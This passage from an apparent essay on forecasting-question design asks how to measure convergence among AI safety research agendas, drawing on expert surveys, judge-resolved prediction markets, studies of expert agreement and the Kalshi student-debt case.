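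Question writers also need to decide what happens if nobody runs a survey. For the 85% question, *AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a "resolution council", a group that would give its best estimate, probably guided by later versions of a survey by the research group AI Impacts. This produces an answer even without new data, but forecasters then have to predict the council's guess about the experts' views. Annulling the question avoids that problem, though people may be reluctant to work on a five-year forecast that might never be scored. It would be better to arrange the survey before opening the question.

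### Surveys can be late, and have several answers

AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the obvious candidate for a survey that somebody else will run anyway. Its organisers ask almost identical questions each time, so the answers can be compared across years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

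A question that resolves by survey can leave unclear which survey counts. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) resolves Yes if the median answer in the "next" survey is above 5%. The creator knew of surveys in 2016 and 2022 and thought the next might be in 2028, but one had already taken place in 2023. Its median was exactly 5%, so counting it would have meant resolving No. Two years later, a trader asked which survey counted, and the creator chose the 2024 one and extended the deadline to wait for it.

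Those results were still unpublished in March 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had said in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). So a question should state the year of the survey and a publication deadline.

The question also needs the exact wording of the survey item. In 2023 AI Impacts asked four questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median answer was 5% on three and 10% on the other. A market that mentioned only "the risk of extinction" could have resolved yes or no, depending on which item was used. This market's description does quote the item in full. AI Impacts also showed most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let it ask more questions overall. Five per cent of the 2,778 respondents is about 139 people, so a percentage near 50% would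 have a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Who was asked, and who replied

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed their attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and attendees could pick up to three. Of the 58 who answered, 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth, behind advocacy and policy among others.

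The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and with *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 58 it is 0.092, or about 9 percentage points either way. So if the 58 were a random sample from a large community, the community's figure would plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

The survey respondents weren't a random sample. One critic said the invitations favoured a single cluster of views, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also said that the organisers had put memos by prominent people on the reading list, and that some of these promoted a priority the survey then found to be popular. An organiser accepted that an event on existential risk selects for certain views, but replied that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before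 reading them. This answers the concern about the memos reasonably well, but not the one about the invitations, which determined who could be surveyed.

The margin of error ignores this problem. Suppose a fraction *r* of a population answers, a share *a* of them agrees with some statement, and a share *b* of everyone else would have agreed. The true share is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so the survey is wrong by

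(1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*).

If the 58 respondents came from a community of 1,000, and 40% of the others would have picked technical research, the true figure would be about 39%, far outside the range of 6% to 24%. A larger sample reduces random error, but it reduces bias only if it covers more of the population or resembles it more closely. With 2,778 answers, the AI Impacts survey has a random error of less than 2 points. But its response rate was 15%, so if 40% of respondents and 30% of non-respondents agreed with a statement, its result would be 8.5 points too high.

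AI Impacts tried to reduce and measure response bias in its survey, and its methodology FAQ (2025) is a useful guide for anyone planning one. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents and sent many reminders. It then looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.

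This is good evidence that the 5% didn't come from a few worried enthusiasts. It would be less reassuring for a question about convergence. A median often stays the same when the mix of respondents changes, especially if many people choose a round number, but the share choosing interpretability could move by several points if interpretability researchers were more willing to reply.

Surveying related groups separately helps track the mix of respondents. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* drew on about 375 people in 2024, with one survey for alignment researchers and another for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The two groups overlap, but separate surveys at least keep a sudden influx of effective altruists from looking like a change of opinion among alignment researchers.

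### What quick polls can and can't measure

In summer 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, made the most recent attempt to map disagreement among safety researchers. It asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum rated the same statements plus one more, casting 1,444 votes.

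The two groups sometimes gave quite different impressions of the field:

| Statement | Forum readers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | 84% agreed | Average +0.4 |
| At the margin, work on s-risks matters more than work on existential risks | Average −1.2 | Average +1.2 |

S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Howie Lempel pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more had similar interests. Lempel argued that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on these topics. CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards s-risks, but thought it helped to include people who had thought deeply about them. That is reasonable if the aim is to start a discussion, but in a forecasting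 question the choice of panel would largely determine the answer. Even a random panel of 14 would be too small. The standard deviation on the s-risk statement was 3.2, so the 95% interval around the mean of +1.2 would run from about −0.6 to +3.0.

The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers, suits a question about shared beliefs better than the average does. On this scale it ranges from 0, if everyone gives the same answer, to 5, if half the people are at each extreme. Among forum readers it was 3.1 for whether the safety community neglects non-human suffering and 1.9 for whether compassion should be among the traits that alignment promotes. A forecaster could predict whether the first figure will fall below 2. But CaML notes that it couldn't distinguish neutral people from uncertain ones, so the standard deviation would also fall to 0 if everyone were unsure and chose 0,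 even if nobody had learned anything.

Some of the wording would also mislead anyone measuring convergence on methods. One statement in CaML's second set of polls was that understanding how language models learn is "underrated" relative to instilling specific behaviours. People who agree today may disagree in three years because the method has received more attention by then, so convergence on a method could reduce agreement that it is underrated. The summit survey had a similar problem, since someone who considered technical research vital but well funded had little reason to pick it.

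An earlier poll statement counted opposite views as the same answer. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked people whether they agreed that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Michael Dickens objected that no current approach would work, and that whatever eventually did would look completely different. Brazilek replied that this view counted as disagreement, as did the view that post-training was enough. So a rise in disagreement could mean that people trusted current methods more, or that they had given up on them.

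Vasco Grilo, who declined to answer the second set of questions, told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. His rule of thumb was to clarify each question until it could go on Metaculus, while accepting that fewer people would then take part. CaML replied that there may be a trade-off between precision and accessibility. That trade-off exists, but a survey meant to resolve a forecasting question can ask one carefully written question instead of fifteen quick ones.

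### A drafted survey question

The draft compares two rounds of the same survey. With 200 answers in each round, random error alone could change an agenda's share by up to about 10 percentage points, so the threshold is 10 points. At $50 per person, 200 answers cost $10,000 a round, and the bill would reach $50,000 if everyone replied.

*Will the most popular AI safety agenda have at least ten percentage points more support among researchers in 2029 than the most popular one had in 2027?*

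- Dates: The first survey opens on 1 February 2027, and the creator posts the results by 15 April. Forecasting runs from 1 May 2027 to 31 December 2028. The second survey opens on 1 February 2029, and the question resolves by 30 June 2029.
- Sampling frame: There are two lists. The "2025 list" has every author of at least two works in the 2025 edition of Arb Research's review, and stays the same in both rounds even if people leave the field. The "recent list" has every author of at least two papers that the conference-paper tracker put in its safety class in the two calendar years before the survey. Anyone on both lists stays only on the 2025 list.
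- Sample: The creator invites 500 people chosen at random from each list, or the whole list if it is shorter.
- Invitation: It describes "a short survey about research priorities" and names no agenda. Everyone who finishes receives $50, and the creator sends three reminders over six weeks.
- Wording: "If every technical AI safety researcher had to spend the next two years on just one of these agendas, which should it be?"
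- Options: The tracker's 17 safety subdomains, with one-sentence definitions fixed before the first round, appear in random order. "None of these" and "Don't know" come last.
- Calculation: For each agenda, take its share of the answers from each list and average the two shares, so that growth in one list doesn't change the balance. "None of these" and "Don't know" stay in the denominator. Compare the highest average in 2029 with the highest in 2027, even if they belong to different agendas.
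- Response rate: Each list must produce at least 100 answers and a response rate of at least 20%. If the first round falls short, the question never opens. If the second falls short, the creator reopens it for four weeks at $100 per person, and annuls the question if that fails too.
- Fallback: If the creator has not started the second round by 1 March 2029, another group may run it by 31 May with the same frame, wording and options. If nobody does, the platform annuls the question. No other survey can replace it.
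- Resolver: The creator posts the anonymous answers and the calculation by 31 May 2029, or by 7 June if another group ran the survey. Anyone may report an arithmetical error until 14 June.

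## Questions resolved by a named judge or panel

A good survey costs thousands of dollars a round and can measure only how popular an agenda is. Asking forecasters to predict what a named judge or small panel will think on a certain date costs much less. A judge can also answer questions that counting papers or votes can't settle, such as whether an agenda has produced anything important. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the research.

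### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the case for such questions in October 2022, in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*. Wentworth found that nearly all of Manifold's AI markets were about when AI would reach some level of capability, and the answers would rarely change what an alignment researcher does on a given day. Wentworth wanted to know which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable in a year or two, and whether certain abstract mathematics would ever apply to real systems. More generally, Wentworth wanted to know what would later seem to have deserved more attention, and what would turn out to have been a waste of time.

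Question writers were advised to imagine a researcher's or grantmaker's working day and ask which predictions would be most informative for that work. In the discussion, one reader raised criticisms of Metaculus. Wentworth replied that these were about the quality of answers, which might become the main problem later, but that good questions were currently scarcer than good answers.

This seems right about the markets of 2022, when hardly anyone was asking about research agendas. But the two problems are harder to separate once a judge is involved. A forecast of what a judge will consider important is useful mainly to people who trust that judge.

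A verdict on one agenda also isn't evidence of convergence. Wentworth suggested asking several questions about each agenda, including how promising it will seem and how far its framing of problems will spread. The question about spread comes closest to measuring convergence, because an agenda whose framing other groups adopt is becoming a shared standard.

### The tailcalled markets

A LessWrong user called tailcalled took up the idea and announced four markets on 20 October 2022. Each asked whether tailcalled would think, four years later, that a research programme had "achieved something important". A fifth market, on Belief State Geometry, has the same deadline. Accrue, a site that lists Manifold's markets, showed these figures in June 2026, when all five were still open:

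| Programme | Main idea | Traders | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Abstractions | Any way of learning about the world will arrive at the same simple concepts | 31 | 13% |
| Shard Theory | Training gives an AI many small values, each active in certain situations | 22 | 14% |
| Infrabayesianism | A mathematical theory of learning for agents that can't model the whole world | 22 | 10% |
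| Brain-Like AGI | Safety for AI that learns in roughly the way a brain does | 20 | 22% |
| Belief State Geometry | How a model's internals represent its uncertainty about the source of its data | 24 | 24% |

These prices would imply a 60% chance of at least one Yes if the five outcomes were independent. They aren't, because tailcalled decides them all. If tailcalled turned out to have a low bar for "important", several markets could resolve Yes together.

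*Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved something important* had short criteria. The judge, tailcalled, would look for "important good results" since the opening date and would probably ask respected researchers for advice, unless the answer was obvious. Wentworth was one of the two researchers given as examples, even though Natural Abstractions is his own programme. The description also gave tailcalled's starting opinion that the programme had slowed down or got stuck. Including the judge's starting opinion is good practice because it gives traders some idea of what would count as a surprise.

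The comments show how much was still unclear. One trader asked what would happen if the research led somewhere else. The judge, tailcalled, replied that pointing to a good new direction would count as an achievement, but that an unrelated change of direction might not. Another trader offered to bet up to 50,000 mana on No, but wanted to talk to tailcalled about their "current feelings" first. This was sensible, because the market was about the judge's feelings. But if the judge had agreed, a private conversation could have helped the trader predict the resolution more than reading about natural abstractions would.

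The price fell from 27% in September 2024 to 13% in June 2026. The market has about 30 traders, so it's hard to tell whether they learned something about the research or about tailcalled, or whether a few of them just sold.

### Judging what the field should do

The alignment researcher Jacob Pfau wrote the Manifold market *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should…* It would resolve Yes if Pfau thought that a plurality of the field should focus on the safety of AI systems that do AI research. In January 2025, while he was still deciding, the market stood at 52% with 22 traders.

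Pfau, the judge, resolved the question No on 21 January, reasoning that interpretability could usefully absorb more researchers than work on automated AI research could. Pfau called it a "very hard question to resolve" and said that No was only marginally better. A price near 50% was therefore probably about right, since Pfau was almost evenly split.

The criteria also allowed a Yes if Pfau's priority was a theoretical problem whose most likely first application was automated AI research. Pfau thought that interpretability, if it succeeded, might well help make automated research safe. Pfau answered No after deciding that the spirit of the question was narrower, but another judge with the same opinions could have answered Yes.

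The word "should" is a bigger problem for measuring convergence, because Pfau could have given the same answer whether the field had united behind interpretability or split into 70 agendas. The judge of a question about convergence has to assess what researchers are doing or what they believe.

### The Superalignment market

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had 163 traders, far more than the others. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The market's creator promised not to bet because the criteria were subjective. The creator listed some results that would qualify, such as finding the circuit that does addition in GPT-3, showing how it develops in training, and editing it to produce chosen errors. The creator could also accept a result not on the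 list, on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

The criteria also required a breakthrough about as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was for deep learning. One trader would have bet Yes based on the title alone but considered this a very high bar. Another argued that understanding addition in GPT-3 would be impressive but not a breakthrough in alignment. The examples and the comparison implied different standards, so a result could have met only one of them.

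Nobody had to choose between them because, under a further clause, the market would resolve No if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing a breakthrough. It resolved No on 17 May 2024, the day news outlets reported the team's dissolution. The clause made the judge's job easy, but it also made a question about research depend partly on how long the team would last, so a trader who was pessimistic about OpenAI's management could have profited without knowing anything about alignment.

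### Imagining thirty experts

Manifold's *How will competing views of AI identity…* resolves according to its creator's estimate of expert opinion. An AI system's identity, if it has one, might belong to a single running copy, to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or to the character the model plays. In early 2030, the creator will review the literature and imagine how the top 30 or so experts would choose among these views. The market's payout will be divided in the same proportions. If the creator imagines 18 of 30 choosing the weights, each share in "weights" will pay 60% of its full value.

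The design would suit research agendas and needs no threshold, but its prices can't show whether traders expect convergence. The three prices stood at 32%, 37% and 32%, after rounding, with a single trader. Each option's price is its *expected* share, so a trader should put all three near a third either when expecting the experts to split evenly or when certain that they will all agree but with no idea on which option.

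A second market on the largest of the three shares could separate them. It would trade near 33% if people expected an even split and near 100% if they expected complete agreement.

### Asking three AI models

Peter McCluskey's market, Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, is the closest of these to a question about convergence. It resolves a year after a Metaculus question about the arrival of AGI, or is void if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050. McCluskey will decide mainly by asking three leading AI models, using a prompt that is already public:

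- At least 90% of leading AI developers must have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe.
- At least two-thirds of well-informed people must agree that the plan's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and that delaying for more safety research would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- The plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the moon landing, or as three other named projects were at stated times.
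- The models should interpret the prompt as people would have understood it in March 2025.

McCluskey will also read discussions among human experts to check that the models summarised them fairly, and has promised not to trade. The price was 35%, with 10 traders.

The prompt is unusually careful, and the comparison with Apollo gives people a sensible basis for arguing about what counts as "clear". The choice of models is less carefully specified. If the market had resolved at the time of writing, McCluskey expected to use DeepSeek R1 and two different models through the search service Perplexity. Two of the three judges would then have relied on the same search engine and could have made the same mistakes. The description also has no rule for settling disagreements between the models.

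Some market designers avoid judges. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes how the startup planned to choose student research projects in October 2025 by letting people bet on each proposal's results. The results included whether a LessWrong post would get 50 upvotes, whether a top conference would accept the paper, and whether it would receive 10 citations within a year. Anyone can check these results, but they measure something closer to popularity than to the importance Wentworth wanted to predict.

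### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a standing group of experts who resolve questions for many forecasters. The forecasting project Parallel Forecast launched a beta version for AI questions, made up of volunteer researchers. Any forecasting project could send it a question, and the organisers could choose the voters for each question at random.

The council was meant for questions that are important but hard to observe. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that by 2020 an AI system would reach superhuman level at the board game Othello by playing only against itself. The technology probably existed by 2020, but nobody had bothered to build the system. A council could decide whether somebody could have built it, so forecasters wouldn't have to guess whether anyone would try. It could also judge how plausible a research agenda looked after three years, much as tailcalled planned to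 do alone.

The organisers added the condition that, for every judged question, the underlying event should be easier to forecast than the evaluator's opinion, because otherwise people will study the evaluator instead of the event.

The shared service doesn't seem to have been widely adopted, since all the later markets described above rely on their creators to resolve them. The idea still appears in Arb Research's list of questions, although Metaculus' similar question about alignment techniques relies on a survey instead.

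### How often experts agree

The best evidence on how reliable such judges might be comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. A language model wrote 135 research proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

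Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement with people outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for judgments that a researcher had discussed and also felt strongly confident about. Those made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

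Baig and colleagues then built a test from the 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgments and scores at least 2 points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The figure rises to 83% for pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 qualify. The 77% estimate therefore applies after most of the hard cases have been removed. The writer of a forecasting question can't remove them, because nobody knows in advance whether a case will be hard.

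These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a single judge is. Suppose that each yes-or-no question has a right answer and that every judge independently finds it with probability *r*. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*A* = *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which gives *r* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

An agreement rate of 77% corresponds to judges who are right 87% of the time, and one of 53% to judges who are right 62% of the time. If a forecaster thinks the true answer is Yes with probability *p*, the best forecast of the judge's answer is

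*q* = *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

Someone who is 95% sure should therefore forecast 83% with the better judge and only 61% with the worse one. Knowing more about the research hardly helps with the worse judge.

A majority of three judges would be right about 95% of the time if each were right 87% of the time, but only 68% if each were right 62% of the time. Even these figures hold only if the judges make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for people who trained in the same programmes and read the same forums.

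Real judges may well do better than the researchers in *TASTE*. A LessWrong reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A judge with a month to decide could at least avoid misreading, which caused 17% of the disagreements. Judges in 2030 will also look back at results. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), human reviewers chose between two options after learning the outcome, and 170 of their 172 clear choices matched the label. That rate is probably too high to expect for research agendas, because people can know every result an agenda has produced and still disagree about whether it was important.

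Other disagreements in *TASTE* would remain however much the researchers read. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Much the same disagreements keep the field divided. If a single judge resolves the question, the answer still depends on these issues, but only on that person's view of them.

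Detailed standards can help if they list things a judge can check. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts scored AI responses to physical risks on separate items, such as whether the response identified the source of the risk and whether it chose the right next action. Their agreement on each item (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.97 and 1. The researchers in *TASTE* also had a written rubric, but they used it to grade overall quality, and their agreement started out close to chance.

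### How far to trust an AI judge

The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the other models scored close to chance. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks, because the researchers had discussed the proposals before labeling them and the models had not. After a reader objected, the author agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

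The models' answers also depended on things that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that prompt wording can matter even more. LLaMA-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the weak research proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with an "aggressive" one, but the share of sound proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%.

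McCluskey's models would have an easier task, since they would mostly report whether people had agreed on a plan, rather than judge which research is good. Publishing the prompt also stops anyone from choosing the wording later to get a particular answer. But the models' developers would have a stake in the outcome, because a Yes would mean that their plan was safe. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by thezvi in *AI #191*, warns that powerful parties may press AI companies to slant models that make important decisions. For now, it is best to have an AI model collect the evidence and people vote on the answer.

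### Drafting a panel question

Some safeguards are easy to adopt. Pfau, McCluskey and the Superalignment creator all barred the judge from trading in their markets, although Pfau had to sell a small stake first. Judges should also keep their opinions to themselves until they vote, or post them where every forecaster can read them. They can show how strict they are by judging some past results before the question opens, which would have answered most of the Superalignment traders' complaints. Any question that runs for years also needs a backup judge in case the first one loses interest, changes jobs or dies.

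A panel also needs a rule for disagreement. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes using at least three experts and setting an item aside as ambiguous if agreement is below 60%. If agreement means the share of experts on the majority side, this rule would never set aside a yes-or-no question with three or five judges, because the majority always has at least 60%. Requiring four out of five judges to agree would set aside questions that split three to two.

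Whether the judges should talk before voting depends on the question. If they are deciding whether a research agenda achieved something, discussion may catch mistakes. If the question is whether experts agree, discussion could create the agreement the question is meant to detect. The draft question below is about agreement, so the judges vote separately.

*In January 2030, will at least four of five judges choose the same agenda as the one that did most for AI safety in 2027–2029?*

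- Dates: Forecasting opens on 15 January 2027 and closes on 31 December 2029. The judges vote in January 2030, and the question resolves by 28 February.
- Judges: The creator names five technical safety researchers before opening. They must have different employers and work mainly on different agendas.
- Wording: "Which agenda's results from 2027 to 2029 did most to help people make AI systems safe?" The options are the 17 subdomains in the conference-paper tracker, with definitions fixed on the opening day, and "none of these".
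- Baseline: Before opening, each judge answers the same question about 2024–2026 and posts a page of reasons. If four already choose the same agenda, the question does not open.
- Votes: Each judge votes privately, without discussing the question with the others. The creator publishes all the votes and reasons together. Four votes for "none of these" resolve No.
- Conflicts: Judges may not forecast or trade on the question, and may not tell anyone how they expect to vote.
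- Successors: Each judge has a named reserve who works on the same agenda and follows the same rules. A reserve votes by 14 February if the judge has not voted by 31 January. With fewer than five votes, the creator annuls the question.

Because the judges work on different agendas, a Yes would require at least three of them to choose an agenda other than their own. That would be fairly strong evidence of agreement. A No would be weaker evidence against it, because even if each judge independently had an 80% chance of choosing the leading agenda, the question would resolve No about a quarter of the time.

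## Writing criteria that leave little to argue about

Judges matter most when a question's wording leaves the answer unclear. If the rules never define "dominant", even five judges can argue for weeks about whether an agenda with 35% of the papers qualifies. Good criteria settle such arguments before anyone forecasts, and forecasters have already catalogued most of the ways criteria fail.

### Six failures

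The forecasting project Parallel Forecast, which also launched the resolution council, describes the first five of these in *Best practices for question writing*. Its examples are mostly about AI progress, but each failure can also affect questions about convergence.

An ambiguous term has several reasonable meanings. In "Will AI control become a mainstream agenda by 2029?", "mainstream" could refer to control's share of papers or to whether every large AI company has a control team. Even everyday verbs can be ambiguous. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, people on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, traded more than $47 million on who would "perform" in the halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the show but didn't audibly sing. According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, the rival site Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its own rules more narrowly.

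Resolution criteria can be clearly worded and still fail to cover a case. Suppose a question resolves Yes if "a survey finds that most safety researchers favour interpretability". If a survey finds a majority in universities but a minority in companies, the criteria don't settle the answer.

A question resolves spuriously when an event satisfies its wording but not its intent. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about deadly incidents in the politically contested South China Sea, which would have resolved Yes if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat. Similarly, "Will employees of three leading AI companies publish a joint paper endorsing one agenda?" could resolve Yes because three interns wrote a workshop paper.

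A question has a trivial route to Yes if the answer depends mainly on something its writer didn't mean to ask about. Forecasters once considered when an AI system would play Angry Birds at a superhuman level, and the answer depended mostly on whether any competent team would bother to try. "Will Arb Research's review list fewer than 35 agendas in 2028?" has the same problem. A Yes could mean that the field had converged, but it's more likely that Arb Research would have merged some headings or had less money for the review.

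Badly set thresholds make the answer obvious or let a strange exception decide it. Automating 100% of jobs could take much longer than automating 99.999%, just because a few odd jobs are hard to automate. "Will *all* alignment researchers accept this claim?" has the same problem, since one contrarian can hold out forever. "Will interpretability have at least 5% of safety papers?" is too easy, because interpretability already has about 28% in the conference-paper tracker.

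A question's headline can be broader than its resolution criteria. "Will AI safety research converge?" is a bad headline for a count of papers at three conferences, even if the count is careful, because people quote the headline and the probability, and few quote the criteria. Each clause added to remove an ambiguity may also move the criteria further from the headline. Metaculus tells its moderators to check that the headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria, and to remove complications that don't make the question more insightful.

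### The Metaculus standard

Metaculus' guidelines and approval checklist are a sensible minimum for any platform. Besides the clairvoyance test, these rules matter most for convergence:

- Dates should be absolute. "Before January 1, 2030" will still be clear in three years, while "within three years of opening" sends people looking for the opening date.
- The writer should decide whether the question is about a source or about the truth. Metaculus assumes it is about the truth unless the writer says otherwise. If the question is about the tracker's published figure, mistakes included, the criteria have to say so.
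- If the truth is what matters, the question should name fallback sources.
- The answer shouldn't depend on somebody saying particular words, unless they are formal or well-defined terms. "Will OpenAI announce that the field has converged?" breaks this rule. People under pressure to make a statement, or to avoid one, tend to choose vague language.
- The criteria shouldn't depend on how another Metaculus question resolves. Copying out the terms in full gives forecasters a chance to notice what is wrong with them.

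Most of the questions drafted so far would also break Metaculus' rule against creators resolving their own questions. An easy fix is for an outside group to publish the count, which an administrator could copy within the 15-minute limit.

Metaculus also strongly discourages changes after a question opens, because people may already have forecast on the old terms, so it is worth paying for criticism before then. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) mentions that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in its criteria, which seems cheap for a question that will take up forecasters' time for three years.

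### The student-debt market

In February 2022, Kalshi notified its US regulator of a new market officially named "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" Kalshi explained in the filing, *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2022), that the market was about broad-based forgiveness, not narrow schemes for groups such as health workers.

Kalshi's *SDEBT* rules carefully defined "broad-based" relief. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000, and every federal borrower had to be eligible, apart from twelve permitted restrictions such as an income limit. The rules listed ten examples of relief that would count and eight that wouldn't, some with the numbers of actual bills. But relief counted only if it came through a bill that had become law or an executive order from the president.

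That summer, a Yes share cost 60 cents and had been as high as 76, according to Luckbox's *Student Debt Bets*. On 24 August, the Biden administration announced its policy. The Education Department proposed to cancel up to $20,000 of certain federal loans for people below an income limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act*. In size and scope, this looked like what the traders had been betting on. But the Secretary of Education acted under an existing emergency statute, not a new law or an executive order, and published the required notice of "waivers and modifications" in the Federal Register, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains.

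Kalshi emailed its traders to say that forgiveness by any other route didn't count. The market would stay open until January 2023 and then resolve No. Kalshi apologised for the confusion and promised to take steps to prevent similar problems.

Kalshi interpreted its rules correctly, and the question would have passed the clairvoyance test. But Kalshi had written pages about what kind of relief would count and taken for granted how it would arrive. Anyone who bought Yes at 60 cents and held it lost their whole stake, even though the event in the title seemed to have happened.

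The title also left unclear whether "forgiven" meant announced or carried out. Courts blocked the plan that November, and the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2023. A market on whether borrowers' debts had been cancelled by the end of 2022 would probably have resolved No as well.

Gil calls a question misaligned if its criteria are clear but don't cover what the person asking cares about. In an earlier example, North Korea launched a missile, but the market's rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch, and it refused. Gil notes that this mostly hurt the forecasters. They were apparently predicting the missile, so the price was still useful to anyone reading it. If they had noticed the clause, they would have had to predict the Department's publicity policy instead.

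Someone writing a question about convergence could easily make the same mistake by defining "interpretability" over two pages and then counting only conference papers, which leave out much of what AI companies publish.

Sometimes a better title is enough. Manifold's 2026 market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* allows the same two legal routes as the student-debt market, but names both in its title. Its criteria define an "AI safety requirement" by its purpose and give examples such as incident reporting. Kalshi had more trouble in 2026 with a market on Iran's leader, which had a special rule for death. In a statement reproduced in *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets*, Kalshi maintained that the rules were clear but accepted that traders hadn't found them prominent enough. It repaid the traders' fees and net losses.

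### Detailed rules or stated intent

The researcher David Manheim thinks that forecasters rely too much on rules, and compares the choice between rules and principles to one in accounting. American accounting tries to cover each situation with a rule, while international standards rely more on principles such as consistency and honesty. Principles take less work than rules at the start, but more when a difficult case turns up.

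According to Manheim, forecasters want to know exactly what will earn them points, while readers want an answer to the question they had in mind. Readers lose out when the wording doesn't match that question. For instance, a question meant to predict COVID-19 cases in early 2020 might instead have predicted how fast the authorities could roll out tests.

Manheim also gives the example of asking whether a particular gun-control bill will pass the Senate with 51 votes. This question is clear, but it resolves No if Congress puts the same measures into a different bill. Asking about "a bill such as" this one is vaguer, but any disputes will at least be about things the reader cares about.

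One critic replied that Metaculus already leans towards rules, and that it was hard to see what else a move towards principles would change besides putting a question's intent above its wording. Manheim settled on the narrower position that resolvers should follow clear wording whatever the intent was, and use the intent only to choose between readings when the wording is ambiguous.

The critic still had a good point that wording can be clear to one person and unclear to another. An argument over the answer then becomes one over whether the wording was clear. Flexible resolution may work for a small group of like-minded people, but it's harder among strangers, especially if they have money at stake. Gil adds that more discretion gives an arbiter more room to be corrupt, but didn't consider this a big problem on the platforms of 2021.

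Manheim's compromise wouldn't have helped the student-debt traders, because the wording in that case was clear. It would help more with questions about convergence, which run for years. Gil points out that ambiguity is harder to avoid over long periods because the world has more time to change. It is probably best to write a full set of rules and add one sentence of intent that decides only the cases the rules don't cover, such as "This question is meant to measure whether one agenda attracts far more published work than any other." If a conference changed its name in 2028, the resolver would then know what to do without a rule about names.

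### Can a machine write the criteria?

Since checking for loopholes is tedious, Astral Codex Ten likes the idea of having language models write out pages of edge cases. A company called FutureSearch has gone further and automated the whole job. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe the process:

1. They collected 2,500 "seeds", which were 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts.
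2. An AI agent with web access read each seed and suggested up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073.
3. Another agent rewrote each one with definitions, dates and a source. Its instructions were to pick the threshold where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally with a probability between 30% and 70%.
4. Separate agents rated each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three survived.
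5. The team removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, or about one draft in nine.

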